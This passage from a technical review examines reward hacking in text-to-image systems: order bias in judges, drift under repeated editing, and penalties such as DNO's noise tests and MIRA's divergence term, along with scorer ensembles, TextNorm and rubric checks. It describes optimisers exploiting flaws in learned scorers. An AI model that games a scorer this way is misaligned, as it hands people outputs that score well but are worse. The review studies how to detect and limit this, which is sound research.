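| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 52.8% | 54.6% |

The usual way to remove the effect of order is to ask about each pair in both orders and accept only matching answers. Qwen3-VL-4B would then decide fewer than a quarter of the pairs, and it would still be wrong on 37% of those. Larger Qwen models depended less on order but were not clearly more accurate. The wording of the question affected accuracy too. Across eight versions, accuracy on individual criteria had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points. *VisionQ* (2026) also found a strong effect of order in judges without special training,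 and these judges kept most of their accuracy even when the question didn't include the criterion.

Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that a judge is right. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered each visual question five times, and their answers agreed across runs about 93% of the time. Many of those consistent answers were wrong because the models relied on what such pictures usually show. The test used factual questions rather than preferences.

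### Noise that grows during direct noise optimisation

Some faults are too small to notice in one round but become obvious after many. Ye and colleagues followed four pictures from Stable Diffusion XL through 30 steps of direct noise optimisation with PickScore as the target:

| Picture | Start | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.81 | 23.63 | 23.82 | 23.82 | 23.96 | 24.22 | 25.07 |
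| 2 | 23.46 | 24.97 | 25.54 | 24.43 | 25.10 | 25.56 | 26.83 |
| 3 | 22.53 | 25.26 | 26.05 | 25.69 | 26.07 | 25.88 | 25.57 |
| 4 | 22.85 | 24.34 | 25.36 | 25.49 | 25.92 | 26.54 | 26.64 |

As the steps continued, unnatural fine-grained noise appeared in textured areas and the pictures deteriorated. More than half of the average score gain came in the first five steps. The scores also moved erratically. Picture 2's score fell by 1.11 points between steps 10 and 15. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means PickScore predicts that 75% of people would prefer the earlier version.

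Fine-grained noise does a lot of damage during refinement, even though Ye and colleagues also found that fine detail in the starting noise has little effect. They measured single disturbances of a fixed size, while an optimiser takes many steps and searches for the unusual directions to which the scorer is sensitive. If the optimiser also adjusts the noise added late in denoising, the base model has few steps left to correct the result.

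To check whether their search method led to reward hacking, Ye and colleagues optimised images for each of five scorers in turn and evaluated them with the other four. Their search generally did better than the other methods on both the target scorer and the held-out ones. However, they left direct noise optimisation out of their main comparisons because it was unstable. The test therefore supports their search over methods such as best-of-n, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from freezing fine detail.

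### Drift under repeated editing

Faults can also build up without a scorer. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro for an exact copy of its own last output. After about 5 to 10 rounds, the pictures had visible noise, and many developed a green tint and lost texture. In a grid of cartoon faces, four eye colours became two within five rounds. Asking the editor to remove noise each time didn't prevent the damage. Images from three other editors also deteriorated, in different ways. For example, FLUX.2 dev scattered dots over objects, while Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects.

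*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains part of the mechanism. Each round sends the whole picture through the encoder and decoder again, including areas that weren't meant to change, and the losses add up. If each pass kept 97% of the fine texture, 74% would remain after 10 passes and 54% after 20. *Agent Banana* (2026) adds that repeated regeneration pulls untouched areas towards the texture the generator tends to produce, even while each picture looks realistic.

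Colour and brightness drift too. *FreqEdit* (2025) observed colour shifts across the whole picture when Nano Banana made ten edits in a row. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) tracked the brightness level that only 0.1% of pixels exceed. This level rose over successive edits, and examples from Qwen-Image-Edit became overexposed.

Newer editors still lose image quality over repeated edits. *MTEdit* (2026) ran 5,000 sequences of eight edits and scored the quality of every picture. All the methods scored about the same after the first edit. By the eighth, the scores had fallen to 3.51 for Seedream 5.0 Lite, 3.70 for Nano Banana 2 and 3.83 for GPT Image 2. MTEdit's own method for producing such sequences scored between 4.27 and 4.30 throughout.

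Comparing each picture only with the previous one can miss this drift. If each round adds one level of green on the 0–255 scale and the alarm goes off at a difference of five, that comparison never triggers it, while comparing with the first picture triggers it in the fifth round. The test also has to include enough rounds and confirm that the editor is still making the requested changes. *ACEdit* (2026) therefore uses ten edits, measures the change in HPSv3 between the first and last, and separately scores how well the final picture follows the instructions. In *FreqEdit*'s comparison, the method with the highest picture quality followed instructions worst.

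The most direct fix is to mark the area to edit and copy everything else back from the earlier image. A system with access to the latents can also keep them between rounds to avoid encoding the image repeatedly. Combining several edits into one request reduces the number of passes, but the editor may then miss some of the edits. In the *EdiVal-Agent* tests, GPT-Image-1 scored 38.35 for following three instructions given one at a time and 28.78 when it received all three at once.

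*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) shows the same trade-off when a vision-language model directs the edits. In one example, the model prompted Qwen-Image-Edit to correct the characters' hands. The first two edits changed the hands and largely preserved the scene, but by the fifth, the picture had deteriorated in ways unrelated to the correction. The paper recommends rules for stopping early and keeping a better picture from a previous round.

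Such a rule needs a scorer that can detect the damage. Nano Banana Pro first commented on the noise after 20 to 37 rounds on average, depending on the picture. Of 23 automatic quality measures tested on the copies, only two gave the later copies worse scores in every case. On BRISQUE, a widely used measure where lower is better, one clean original scored 34.1 and its noisy twentieth copy scored −9.8, so a system selecting by BRISQUE score would have chosen the noisy copy.

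## Keeping the result close to what the base model would produce

The easiest way to keep an image close to what the base model would produce is to limit the search. In best-of-n selection, this means using a small n, which limits how common any flaw can become among the selected images. In refinement and gradient ascent, it means using few rounds, short steps, or both. All of these limits also prevent some real improvement, so it is hard to choose where to stop.

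### When to stop

The optimised score is little help in detecting when an image has drifted from what the base model would produce, because the score usually keeps rising as optimisation continues. When Tang and colleagues ran direct noise optimization (DNO) on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.37 at the start to 5.75 after one minute, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five.

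A second scorer gives a more useful signal. Suppose a system optimises the bicycle picture for PickScore and checks ImageReward every five steps, with these invented results:

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (optimised) | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| ImageReward (checked) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

If the rule is to stop after two checks without a new best ImageReward score, the system stops at step 20 and returns the picture from step 10. Waiting for two checks prevents one low score from ending the search. The rule doesn't catch errors that both scorers share. ImageReward is also no longer a held-out scorer, because it helped choose the picture, so a fair test of the result needs a third scorer or human judges.

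A user who has no second scorer can save a picture every few steps and choose by eye. For best-of-n, a developer can choose n in advance by generating 64 pictures per prompt. People can then blindly compare the highest-scoring pictures from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64 to see what each value of n would have produced.

A fixed number of steps suits some prompts better than others. A penalty for moving away from the base model is more flexible, because the search can continue for as long as the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

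### A penalty on the length of the noise

The simplest penalties apply to the starting noise. ReNO's regulariser K depends only on the length of the noise vector. It is the logarithm of the probability density of that length, leaving out a constant:

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2.

For a latent of d = 16,384 numbers, K is highest at a length of almost exactly 128. It is 4 points lower at a length of 130 and 460 points lower at 150, so the penalty strongly discourages large changes in length. But a move of 5 units at right angles to the noise, which barely changes its length, lowers K by only 0.01.

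This penalty misses some noise vectors that random drawing would essentially never produce. For example, a vector in which every number is 1 has length √16,384 = 128, so K is almost at its maximum. But the average of 16,384 random draws has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/128, so this vector's average of 1 is 128 standard deviations above that.

Probability density doesn't reveal the problem either, because every vector of length 128 has the same density under the normal distribution. The all-zeros vector has the highest density, although, as Tang and colleagues point out, random drawing almost never produces anything near it. The all-ones vector is abnormal because its numbers are identical, so a test has to check the numbers themselves as well as the vector's length.

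### Testing the mean and covariance

DNO includes two such tests. The system cuts the noise into m short vectors of k numbers each. With the default k = 2, a latent of 16,384 numbers gives 8,192 pairs zᵢ. In ordinary noise, the average pair is close to (0, 0). The average of the products zᵢzᵢᵀ is close to the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each number has variance 1 and is unrelated to its partner. The system measures the distance from these two expected values:

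M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖.

Two standard inequalities then give upper limits on the probability that ordinary noise would deviate this much:

p₁ = min( 1, 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / (2k)) ),

p₂ = min( 1, 2 · exp(−m · [max(0, √(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m))]² / 2) ).

The paper prints "max" in place of the outer "min", which must be a mistake, since neither limit could then be below 1.

In the all-ones vector, every pair is (1, 1), so M₁ is √2 and p₁ is 2 · e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶. The average product matrix consists of four ones. Subtracting the identity leaves only the two off-diagonal ones, so M₂ is 1 and p₂ is about 2 · e⁻⁶⁵¹. Both tests therefore strongly reject the vector. For ordinary noise, p₁ and p₂ are usually 1.

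DNO adds the following term to the score:

γ × the average of (log p₁ + log p₂) over random shuffles of the noise.

For the all-ones vector, the two logarithms add up to about −4,745. For ordinary noise, both are usually 0, so the penalty has no effect until the noise starts to look abnormal. The shuffles keep the tests from depending on one arbitrary pairing of the numbers.

However, the shuffles also mean that the penalty doesn't depend on where each number is. Suppose we sort the numbers in ordinary noise from smallest to largest, so that the latent changes smoothly from negative at the top to positive at the bottom. A random shuffle turns the sorted noise back into ordinary noise, so sorting doesn't change the average penalty. It doesn't change the latent's length either. Yet the sorted noise is one coarse pattern, and coarse patterns have the most influence on the picture.

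*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes a penalty that would catch this. One part checks the noise's moments (averages of powers of its values), and another checks its power spectrum (its strength at each spatial frequency). Ordinary noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, while sorted noise has most of its strength at the lowest ones. The paper reports that noise optimised with ReNO's penalty often drifts from the normal distribution and gives worse pictures, and that the combined penalty keeps image quality high while the score rises.

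### From a black duck to a white one

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, the optimiser exploits a shortcut in the scorer, but the pictures still look like the base model's. In the second, the pictures fall outside the base model's distribution. Their penalty addresses only the second kind, which they attribute to noise so unusual that the base model's network makes large errors on it.

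They first demonstrated the problem with a toy model that generates points on a ring with a radius of 0.8 to 1.2. The score was highest at (1.4, 1.4), outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps without the penalty, all the points had left the ring. To detect this, they use an indicator P, the smallest value of p₁ or p₂ over 100 random shuffles. P was high for points on the ring and close to zero for points that had left it.

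The main demonstration used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. DNO adjusted the starting noise and all the fresh noise the sampler adds later, more than 800,000 numbers. The prompt was "black duck", and the score was the average brightness of the picture. After 50 updates the duck was white. P had already fallen almost to zero by about update 20, when the duck looked blue. A user could therefore use P to decide when to stop, without a second scorer, although one example is not enough to set a threshold.

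P was also close to zero for all-zero noise, which produced a picture with nothing recognisable in it. The team reports a low P and another poor picture for noise made of one quarter repeated four times, which is surprising because random shuffles break up the repetition.

A larger test used 1,000 random seeds, with the brightness score for prompts about black animals and a darkness score for prompts about white ones. The penalty slightly slowed the rise in score, but it kept the pictures closer to their prompts throughout, as measured by CLIPScore and a second model that rates how well a picture matches a text. In example pairs with almost equal scores, the penalised pictures were more likely to show an animal of the right colour. Comparing pictures with similar scores gives better evidence than comparing them after equal numbers of steps, because a penalty that merely slowed the search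 would also keep pictures closer to their prompts at a given step.

### Weaker protection with learned scorers

The penalty made less difference when the team optimised the aesthetic score, HPSv2 or PickScore. They reduced γ from 1 to 0.1 because P fell much more slowly with these scorers, even without the penalty. They attribute this to the aesthetic predictor itself giving low scores to off-distribution pictures. When they optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty hardly affected the speed of the search, but it stopped the held-out HPSv2 and PickScore values from falling.

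Another possible explanation is that the tests miss some kinds of change. A brightness score probably pushes many noise values in the same direction, which changes their average, but a learned scorer can push some values up and others down. If the 16,384 starting values, taken together as a vector, move 5 units in a direction that leaves their average unchanged, neither test result changes noticeably, even though randomly drawn values would almost never lie that far out in a given direction.

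This could also explain why Ye and colleagues found that DNO's penalty did not eliminate reward hacking with PickScore, including the fine-grained noise that their own low-frequency search is designed to avoid.

Tang and colleagues also compared DNO with best-of-n. After five minutes per picture, penalised DNO scored 8.59 on the aesthetic predictor, 0.324 on HPSv2 and 25.13 on PickScore. After ten minutes, best-of-n scored 6.53, 0.298 and 22.09. DNO is clearly better at raising these scores, but each comparison rated the pictures with the same scorer used to optimise them, so the results don't show which pictures people would prefer.

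### Moving the penalty from noise to pictures

*MIRA*, from October 2025, argues that a limit on the noise is the wrong kind of limit, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Its proof uses a simple model of denoising in which a picture is one number. Each of T steps multiplies the number by θ and adds fresh noise with variance σ². If two runs start from noises z₁ and z₂, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their possible results is

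(z₁ − z₂)² · (θ² − 1) / [2σ² · (1 − θ⁻²ᵀ)].

With 50 steps, σ = 1 and two noises 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.002 if θ is 1.2, about 0.5 if θ is 10 and about 50 if θ is 100. No single limit on the distance between noises can therefore guarantee similar pictures for every network. For a given network, though, halving the distance cuts the divergence to a quarter, so the proof doesn't rule out a limit tight enough for that network.

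*MIRA* instead maximises

r(picture) − β · KL( pictures from z ‖ pictures from z₀ ),

where z₀ is the original noise, z is the optimised noise and β sets the strength of the penalty. In principle, this allows large changes to the noise if they barely affect the picture, and penalises small changes that transform it.

### Does the substitute bound the divergence?

Nobody can calculate this divergence exactly for real images, so *MIRA* replaces it in two stages. The first stage is sound because the divergence between two distributions of finished images is never larger than the divergence between the complete denoising paths that lead to them. A limit on the path divergence would therefore also limit the image divergence.

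The second stage replaces the path divergence with the difference S(z₀) − S(z). S is the sum of σₜ² · ‖gₜ‖² over all denoising steps, where gₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of the mixture at step t. The difference approximates the divergence but is not an upper bound on it. It is negative whenever S(z) is larger than S(z₀), which a true divergence can never be. *MIRA* attributes small negative values to the limited number of samples.

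A deeper problem is that the published algorithm doesn't match the derivation. The derivation evaluates both sums along the path that starts from the optimised noise, but the algorithm calculates S(z₀) once, along the path of the original run, and then treats it as a constant.

For example, suppose a sampler has a single step, σ is 1, the original noise gives results with a mean of 0, and the optimised noise gives results with a mean of 3. The true divergence is 3²/2 = 4.5. Along the optimised path, the first sum averages 10 and the second averages 1, so half the difference is the correct 4.5. But if each sum comes from its own run, both average 1 and the difference averages 0, however far apart the two means are.

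S(z₀) is a constant, so it has no gradient and also has no effect on the updates. The remaining term favours a large S(z). The experiments optimise both the starting noise and the fresh noise at every step. Once all the noise is fixed, each setting produces exactly one picture, and the divergence between two different single pictures is infinite. The substitute therefore doesn't bound the divergence in the objective. It may still keep pictures normal, but only experiments can show that.

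### What MIRA gains and gives up

The main experiments ran 50 updates with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts for 45 animals. MIRA's pictures hardly drifted from the base model's while DNO's drifted steadily, but this comparison is circular because it uses the substitute measure that MIRA optimises. A better test used CMMD, which compares two sets of pictures through their CLIP vectors. The distance from 900 ordinary pictures was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

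A method can also stay close to the base model by changing very little. The average scores suggest that this is part of the explanation:

| Score optimised | No optimisation | Best-of-50 | DNO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.37 | 6.11 | 9.04 | 5.65 |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.285 |
| PickScore | 20.39 | 21.37 | 25.57 | 21.16 |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
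| Darkness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

MIRA achieved 8% of DNO's gain in aesthetic score and 38% of the gain from best-of-50. But for brightness, it achieved 87% of DNO's gain, far more than best-of-50 did. The base model rarely makes a very bright picture of a black animal, so selection has few to choose from, while gradient steps can create one. DNO's small gain on HPSv2 conflicts with the 0.324 that Tang and colleagues report, so the comparison on that scorer is uncertain.

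In three human studies, volunteers saw two pictures for the same prompt and chose the one they would rather receive. A vote for both or neither counted as half a win. The study with Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 100 participants.

| Base model | Score optimised | Compared with | MIRA's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | aesthetic predictor | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
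| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

The first result is strong evidence that DNO had pushed the aesthetic score too far, even with its noise penalty. In one example from *MIRA*, DNO produced a high-scoring picture without the fly specified in the prompt. The much smaller lead on SDXL may be due to the different base model or to HPSv2, which, unlike the aesthetic predictor, uses the prompt. People did not compare MIRA with unoptimised pictures or with best-of-n in any of the studies.

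GPT-4o made those comparisons. With the aesthetic predictor as the target, it preferred MIRA to the unoptimised picture for 27 of the 45 animals, only two more than the 25 for best-of-50, and it preferred DNO for 19. Its instructions were also to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and unnatural lighting, which include several of DNO's typical faults.

### Equal running time

*MIRA* normally takes about five minutes per picture and best-of-50 takes less than two, so a fair comparison has to give them equal time. The next table gives the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4o preferred MIRA to each other method when both had the same running time. The other methods were best-of-50, Feynman–Kac steering, a blockwise selection method called CoDe, and DAS, the particle method that targets the tilted distribution.

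| Rival | Aesthetic predictor | Darkness | Brightness | Rival's peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman–Kac steering, 16 particles | 57.8% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 20.6 GB |
| DAS, 8 particles | 37.8% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 23.9 GB |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 55.6% | 73.3% | 77.8% | 24.5 GB |
| Best-of-50 | 53.3% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 2.6 GB |

MIRA won easily on darkness and brightness, where the score contradicts the prompt. On the aesthetic predictor, the only learned scorer in this test, it beat best-of-50 by 24 prompts to 21 and lost to DAS by 28 to 17. With so few prompts, chance could explain either result. MIRA used 9.0 gigabytes of memory, less than half as much as the steering methods but more than three times as much as best-of-50. These results give a developer using a preference scorer little reason to choose MIRA over simple selection.

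### Does a penalty do more than slow the search?

A penalty and early stopping can have very similar effects. When *MIRA* varied the penalty strength β with darkness as the target, a stronger penalty lowered darkness scores and made the pictures match their prompts better. The paper notes that early stopping would have the same two effects.

To tell whether a penalty on divergence from the base model reduces reward hacking or only slows the rise in score, a test has to compare pictures with equal scores. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) did this for fine-tuning. The penalty slowed the rise in score, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar scores. The closest equivalent at inference time is Tang and colleagues' pairs of animal pictures with nearly equal brightness or darkness. These favour the penalty, but there are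 only a few of them.

Nobody has made this comparison between MIRA and DNO. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 5.75 after one minute, slightly above the 5.65 that MIRA reached after five. The two papers used different settings, but a short DNO run might give pictures as good as MIRA's in a fifth of the time. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare MIRA's pictures with DNO's from the point where the scores match.

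Even a perfect penalty can't correct a scorer's errors about ordinary pictures from the base model, such as the one of the bicycle with the glowing frame. The penalty also limits improvement when the scorer is right, so *GARDO* (2025) applies it selectively.

The right penalty strength also depends on the base model. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on PickScore with different penalty strengths. SDXL produced high-quality images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took 32 hours of processor time.

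### Adjusting a generator that is already fine-tuned

If a generator has already been fine-tuned on a scorer, a developer can weaken the effect during sampling by mixing its predictions with the original model's. Annealed Importance Guidance, by Jena and colleagues, uses the original model in the early, noisy steps, which determine the kind of picture, and gradually switches to the fine-tuned model for the details. In more than 1,500 votes, 36 people found its pictures more varied and of higher quality than the fine-tuned model's, with no loss in how well they matched the prompt. It does little to correct the number or position of objects, because the layout is set in the early steps. *DeRaDiff* mixes the two models in the same proportion at every step to imitate fine-tuning with a stronger penalty. For example, if the original penalty was 500, a mixture of 25% fine-tuned and 75% original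 imitates a penalty of 2,000. For a severely over-optimised version of SDXL, the correct mixture reduced the FID between its pictures and those of a model actually trained at 2,000 from 73.0 to 50.7. For a mildly over-optimised version, the FID fell only from 50.0 to 48.4. Pushing the mixture past 100% fine-tuned brought back signs of reward hacking. Both methods run two networks at every step, which roughly doubles the computation for each picture.

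## Correcting, combining and replacing the scorer

Since a penalty can't correct the score of the glowing bicycle, researchers have also tried to improve the score itself. They have combined scorers, compared a picture's score under different prompts, added checks for known faults, and trained larger scorers on more votes.

Most of these repairs have been tested by fine-tuning generators. Fine-tuning exploits a scorer over hundreds of updates, so a repair that works there will probably help best-of-n selection too. The size of the gain in fine-tuning is a poor guide to the gain in best-of-n, though, because selection can only choose among pictures the base model already makes. The effect on gradient ascent is even harder to predict, since gradient ascent can exploit scorer weaknesses specific to one picture.

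### Sums, ranks and worst scores

Suppose three scorers rate three versions of the bicycle picture, and a developer rescales each score to run from 0 to 1:

| Picture | Appeal | Match with prompt | Realism | Average score | Average rank | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing frame | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Dull but accurate | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
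| Natural colours | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 2.33 | 0.55 |

The average score, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, selects the glowing picture because of its large lead in appeal. The average rank selects the dull picture because its two narrow leads count for more than the glowing picture's single wide one. Choosing the picture whose lowest score is highest selects the one with natural colours.

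With a weighted sum, one scorer that badly overrates a picture can decide the result alone. Combining ranks instead limits the damage, because no error can lift a picture above first place, but it also discards real differences in quality. Under the worst-score rule, overrating a picture has no effect unless that scorer would otherwise have given it the lowest score, but one scorer that underrates good pictures can eliminate them.

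The search method also limits how scores can be combined. Ma and colleagues could average ranks because they were selecting among candidates. ReNO has to sum scores instead because it needs a gradient, and a tiny change to an image usually leaves its rank unchanged.

### Errors that scorers share

Averaging several scorers reduces only the errors that differ between them. In the earlier model, a score is the sum of quality, an error common to all scorers and an error specific to that scorer, all with equal variance. With one scorer, quality accounts for a third of the winner's lead. Averaging four scorers raises this to 44%, and no number of scorers can raise it above 50%. If all the error were independent between scorers, with the same total variance, averaging four would raise quality's share to 67%.

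*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that averaging reduces reward hacking when the scorers are unbiased, but warns that scorers fine-tuned from the same network tend to make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with language models, using scorers that shared a pretrained network and scorers that had separate ones. Combining scorers reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several exploits that the team examined.

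For pictures, the benefit of combining scorers depends on their biases. In the inpainting tests, Yuan and colleagues attribute the ensemble's resistance to reward hacking to the opposite biases of HPSv2 and PickScore in brightness and colour. But opposite biases rarely cancel exactly. When *Pref-GRPO* added CLIP to HPSv2 for fine-tuning, the pictures became less oversaturated but still showed signs of reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found the same after adding an object detector to HPS.

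### Checking for malformed objects

Some faults escape nearly all the usual scorers, so combining them can't help much. *Understanding Reward Hacking* tested this on 202 pairs in which one picture had a visible structural fault, such as a bent tennis racket or a duplicated limb, and the other did not. The table shows how often each scorer gave the sound picture the higher score:

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong |
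|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The team's own check, ArtifactReward, prompts a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer whether the picture contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Using about 200 labelled examples, an automatic procedure rewrote the question until the answers best separated sound from faulty pictures. The team did not train the model itself.

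Fine-tuning Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator, with HPS alone gave a realism grade of 0.45 on the WISE benchmark. Adding the object detector to HPS raised the grade to 0.48, and adding ArtifactReward instead raised it to 0.58. But the grade for looks fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so ArtifactReward may have made the images less appealing, or removed some of the excess that HPS encourages.

The check needs only a finished picture, so a system could use it in best-of-n selection or between rounds of refinement. It still misjudges about one pair in five, and a long search could find pictures that score well because of those mistakes.

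A check can also act as a gate that a picture has to pass before its score counts. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests this for HPSv3, after finding that it gave a picture that followed the prompt's request for black-and-white film a lower score than another picture. A vision-language model would first reject pictures that don't fit the prompt, and HPSv3 would then choose among the rest. With a gate, visual appeal can't make up for a missing requirement, as it can when scores are added together. The paper does not test the idea, and HPSv3's colour preferences would still affect the choice among pictures that pass.

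### TextNorm: one picture, several prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, correct a score by measuring how much it depends on the prompt. Their method, TextNorm, scores the same picture x under the real prompt c and under contrasting prompts c₁, c₂ and so on. Simple rules or a language model produce these by changing, for example, the objects or their number. The corrected score is

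exp(r(x, c)/τ) / [ exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ exp(r(x, cⱼ)/τ) ],

where τ controls how strongly differences between prompts count. An invented example with τ = 1 shows the effect:

| Picture | "a red bicycle" (the prompt) | "a blue bicycle" | "two red bicycles" | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Glossy | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.37 |

The glossy picture has the higher ordinary score, but it scores almost as well under the wrong prompts. If vivid colours add 0.5 to a picture's score under every prompt, all the exponentials grow by the same factor and the TextNorm score does not change. The method therefore removes any bias that is the same for every prompt, but also the credit that an attractive picture deserves. It can't correct a scorer that confuses the prompt with its alternatives.

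To test it, the team built a benchmark called TIA2, with 50 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt. The table gives the probability that a scorer ranks a matching picture above a mismatched one for the same prompt (AUROC), where guessing gives 0.5:

| Scorer | 100 varied prompts | 150 counting prompts | 300 two-object prompts |
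|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

The TextNorm row combines corrected scores from ImageReward and PickScore. For two-object prompts it averages them, and for other prompts it also subtracts a multiple of their variance, which penalises pictures whose two scores differ. If the multiple is 1, a picture with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51, so a picture with two scores of 0.55 would rank higher.

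Much of the gain came from combining the scorers. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone reached 0.764, correction with contrasting prompts raised it to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Correction with random prompts lowered it to 0.641, so the alternative prompts have to describe plausible mistakes. The team adjusted τ and the variance penalty on this same benchmark, which slightly favours TextNorm.

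Unlike most repairs, TextNorm has been tested by human annotators on best-of-n selection. For 90 of the benchmark's prompts, they compared the top four pictures each scorer chose from pools of 16, 64 and 256. On matching the prompt, TextNorm won two to three times as often as it lost against ImageReward and PickScore at every pool size, though the image quality of its picks was similar or slightly lower. Each comparison used the same n for both scorers, so the results don't show whether TextNorm delays the point at which extra candidates start to make the selected pictures worse.

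When Kim, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with reinforcement learning, TextNorm improved the match with the prompt even more, but image quality fell. They suspect this is because they had tuned the method on judgements mainly about matching. The drop is also consistent with TextNorm's formula, which cancels much of the score an image gets for its looks.

### Subtracting the score for an unwanted style

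Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar idea to style in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They score a picture once with a wanted term such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one such as "CG Render", then subtract the second score from the first. The infrared project's score, described earlier, has the same structure.

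The team argues that summing scorers only trades one bias for another, since HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. Subtraction cancels whatever a single scorer adds to a picture under both versions of the prompt. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with the ordinary score and with the difference, and human judges rated pictures for 500 prompts:

| Version | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
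|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Trained on the ordinary score | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Trained on the difference | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The version that people liked far more has almost the same HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores as the original, so a developer who relied on either scorer would have missed the improvement. The two training runs also differ in when they apply the reward and the penalty during denoising, so the subtraction may not explain all of the improvement.

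Selecting images by the plain difference would be risky, because the subtraction also cancels much of the credit for matching the prompt. The paper also gives a formula that keeps this credit. It starts from the score with the unwanted term and adds a multiple of the difference, as in classifier-free guidance. The paper's experiments all test fine-tuning, not selection.

### Five million votes, checklists and a veto

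The largest attempt to train a more robust scorer comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where users compare pictures and vote without knowing which models made them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from October 2026, describes the scorer, which was trained on about five million of these votes.

The team randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation by at most 5% during training. These changes may steady the scores, but the scorer can't learn a limit on colour from them, because a 5% increase raises the saturation of ordinary red paint only from 0.67 to 0.70, far below the glowing frame's 0.96. The team never trained a version without these changes, so nobody knows how much they contribute.

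Five million votes did not prevent reward hacking. When the team fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev on this scorer alone, the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined, and the pictures increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for. The team therefore added three kinds of check, all answered by a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model:

- A checklist of requested content, with about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt. If the picture has no bicycle, the question about the bicycle's colour automatically counts as "no".
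- Questions about unwanted additions, which apply only if the prompt calls for strict adherence. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, but a request for a spaceship with no background does not.
- Detectors for garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism, which the team found when it examined 205 failures of an earlier version.

The team rescales the preference score and the two sets of answers to the same mean and spread, then adds them with equal weights. If a detector finds a fault, a positive preference score such as +1.8 becomes 0, while a negative one such as −0.5 stays the same. A picture gets no bonus for passing the detectors' checks, so the generator can't raise its score just by passing them.

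The next table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the fine-tuned model to the original, with either Arena's scorer or PickScore as the preference score:

| Training signal | Arena's scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Plus requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus unwanted additions, all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
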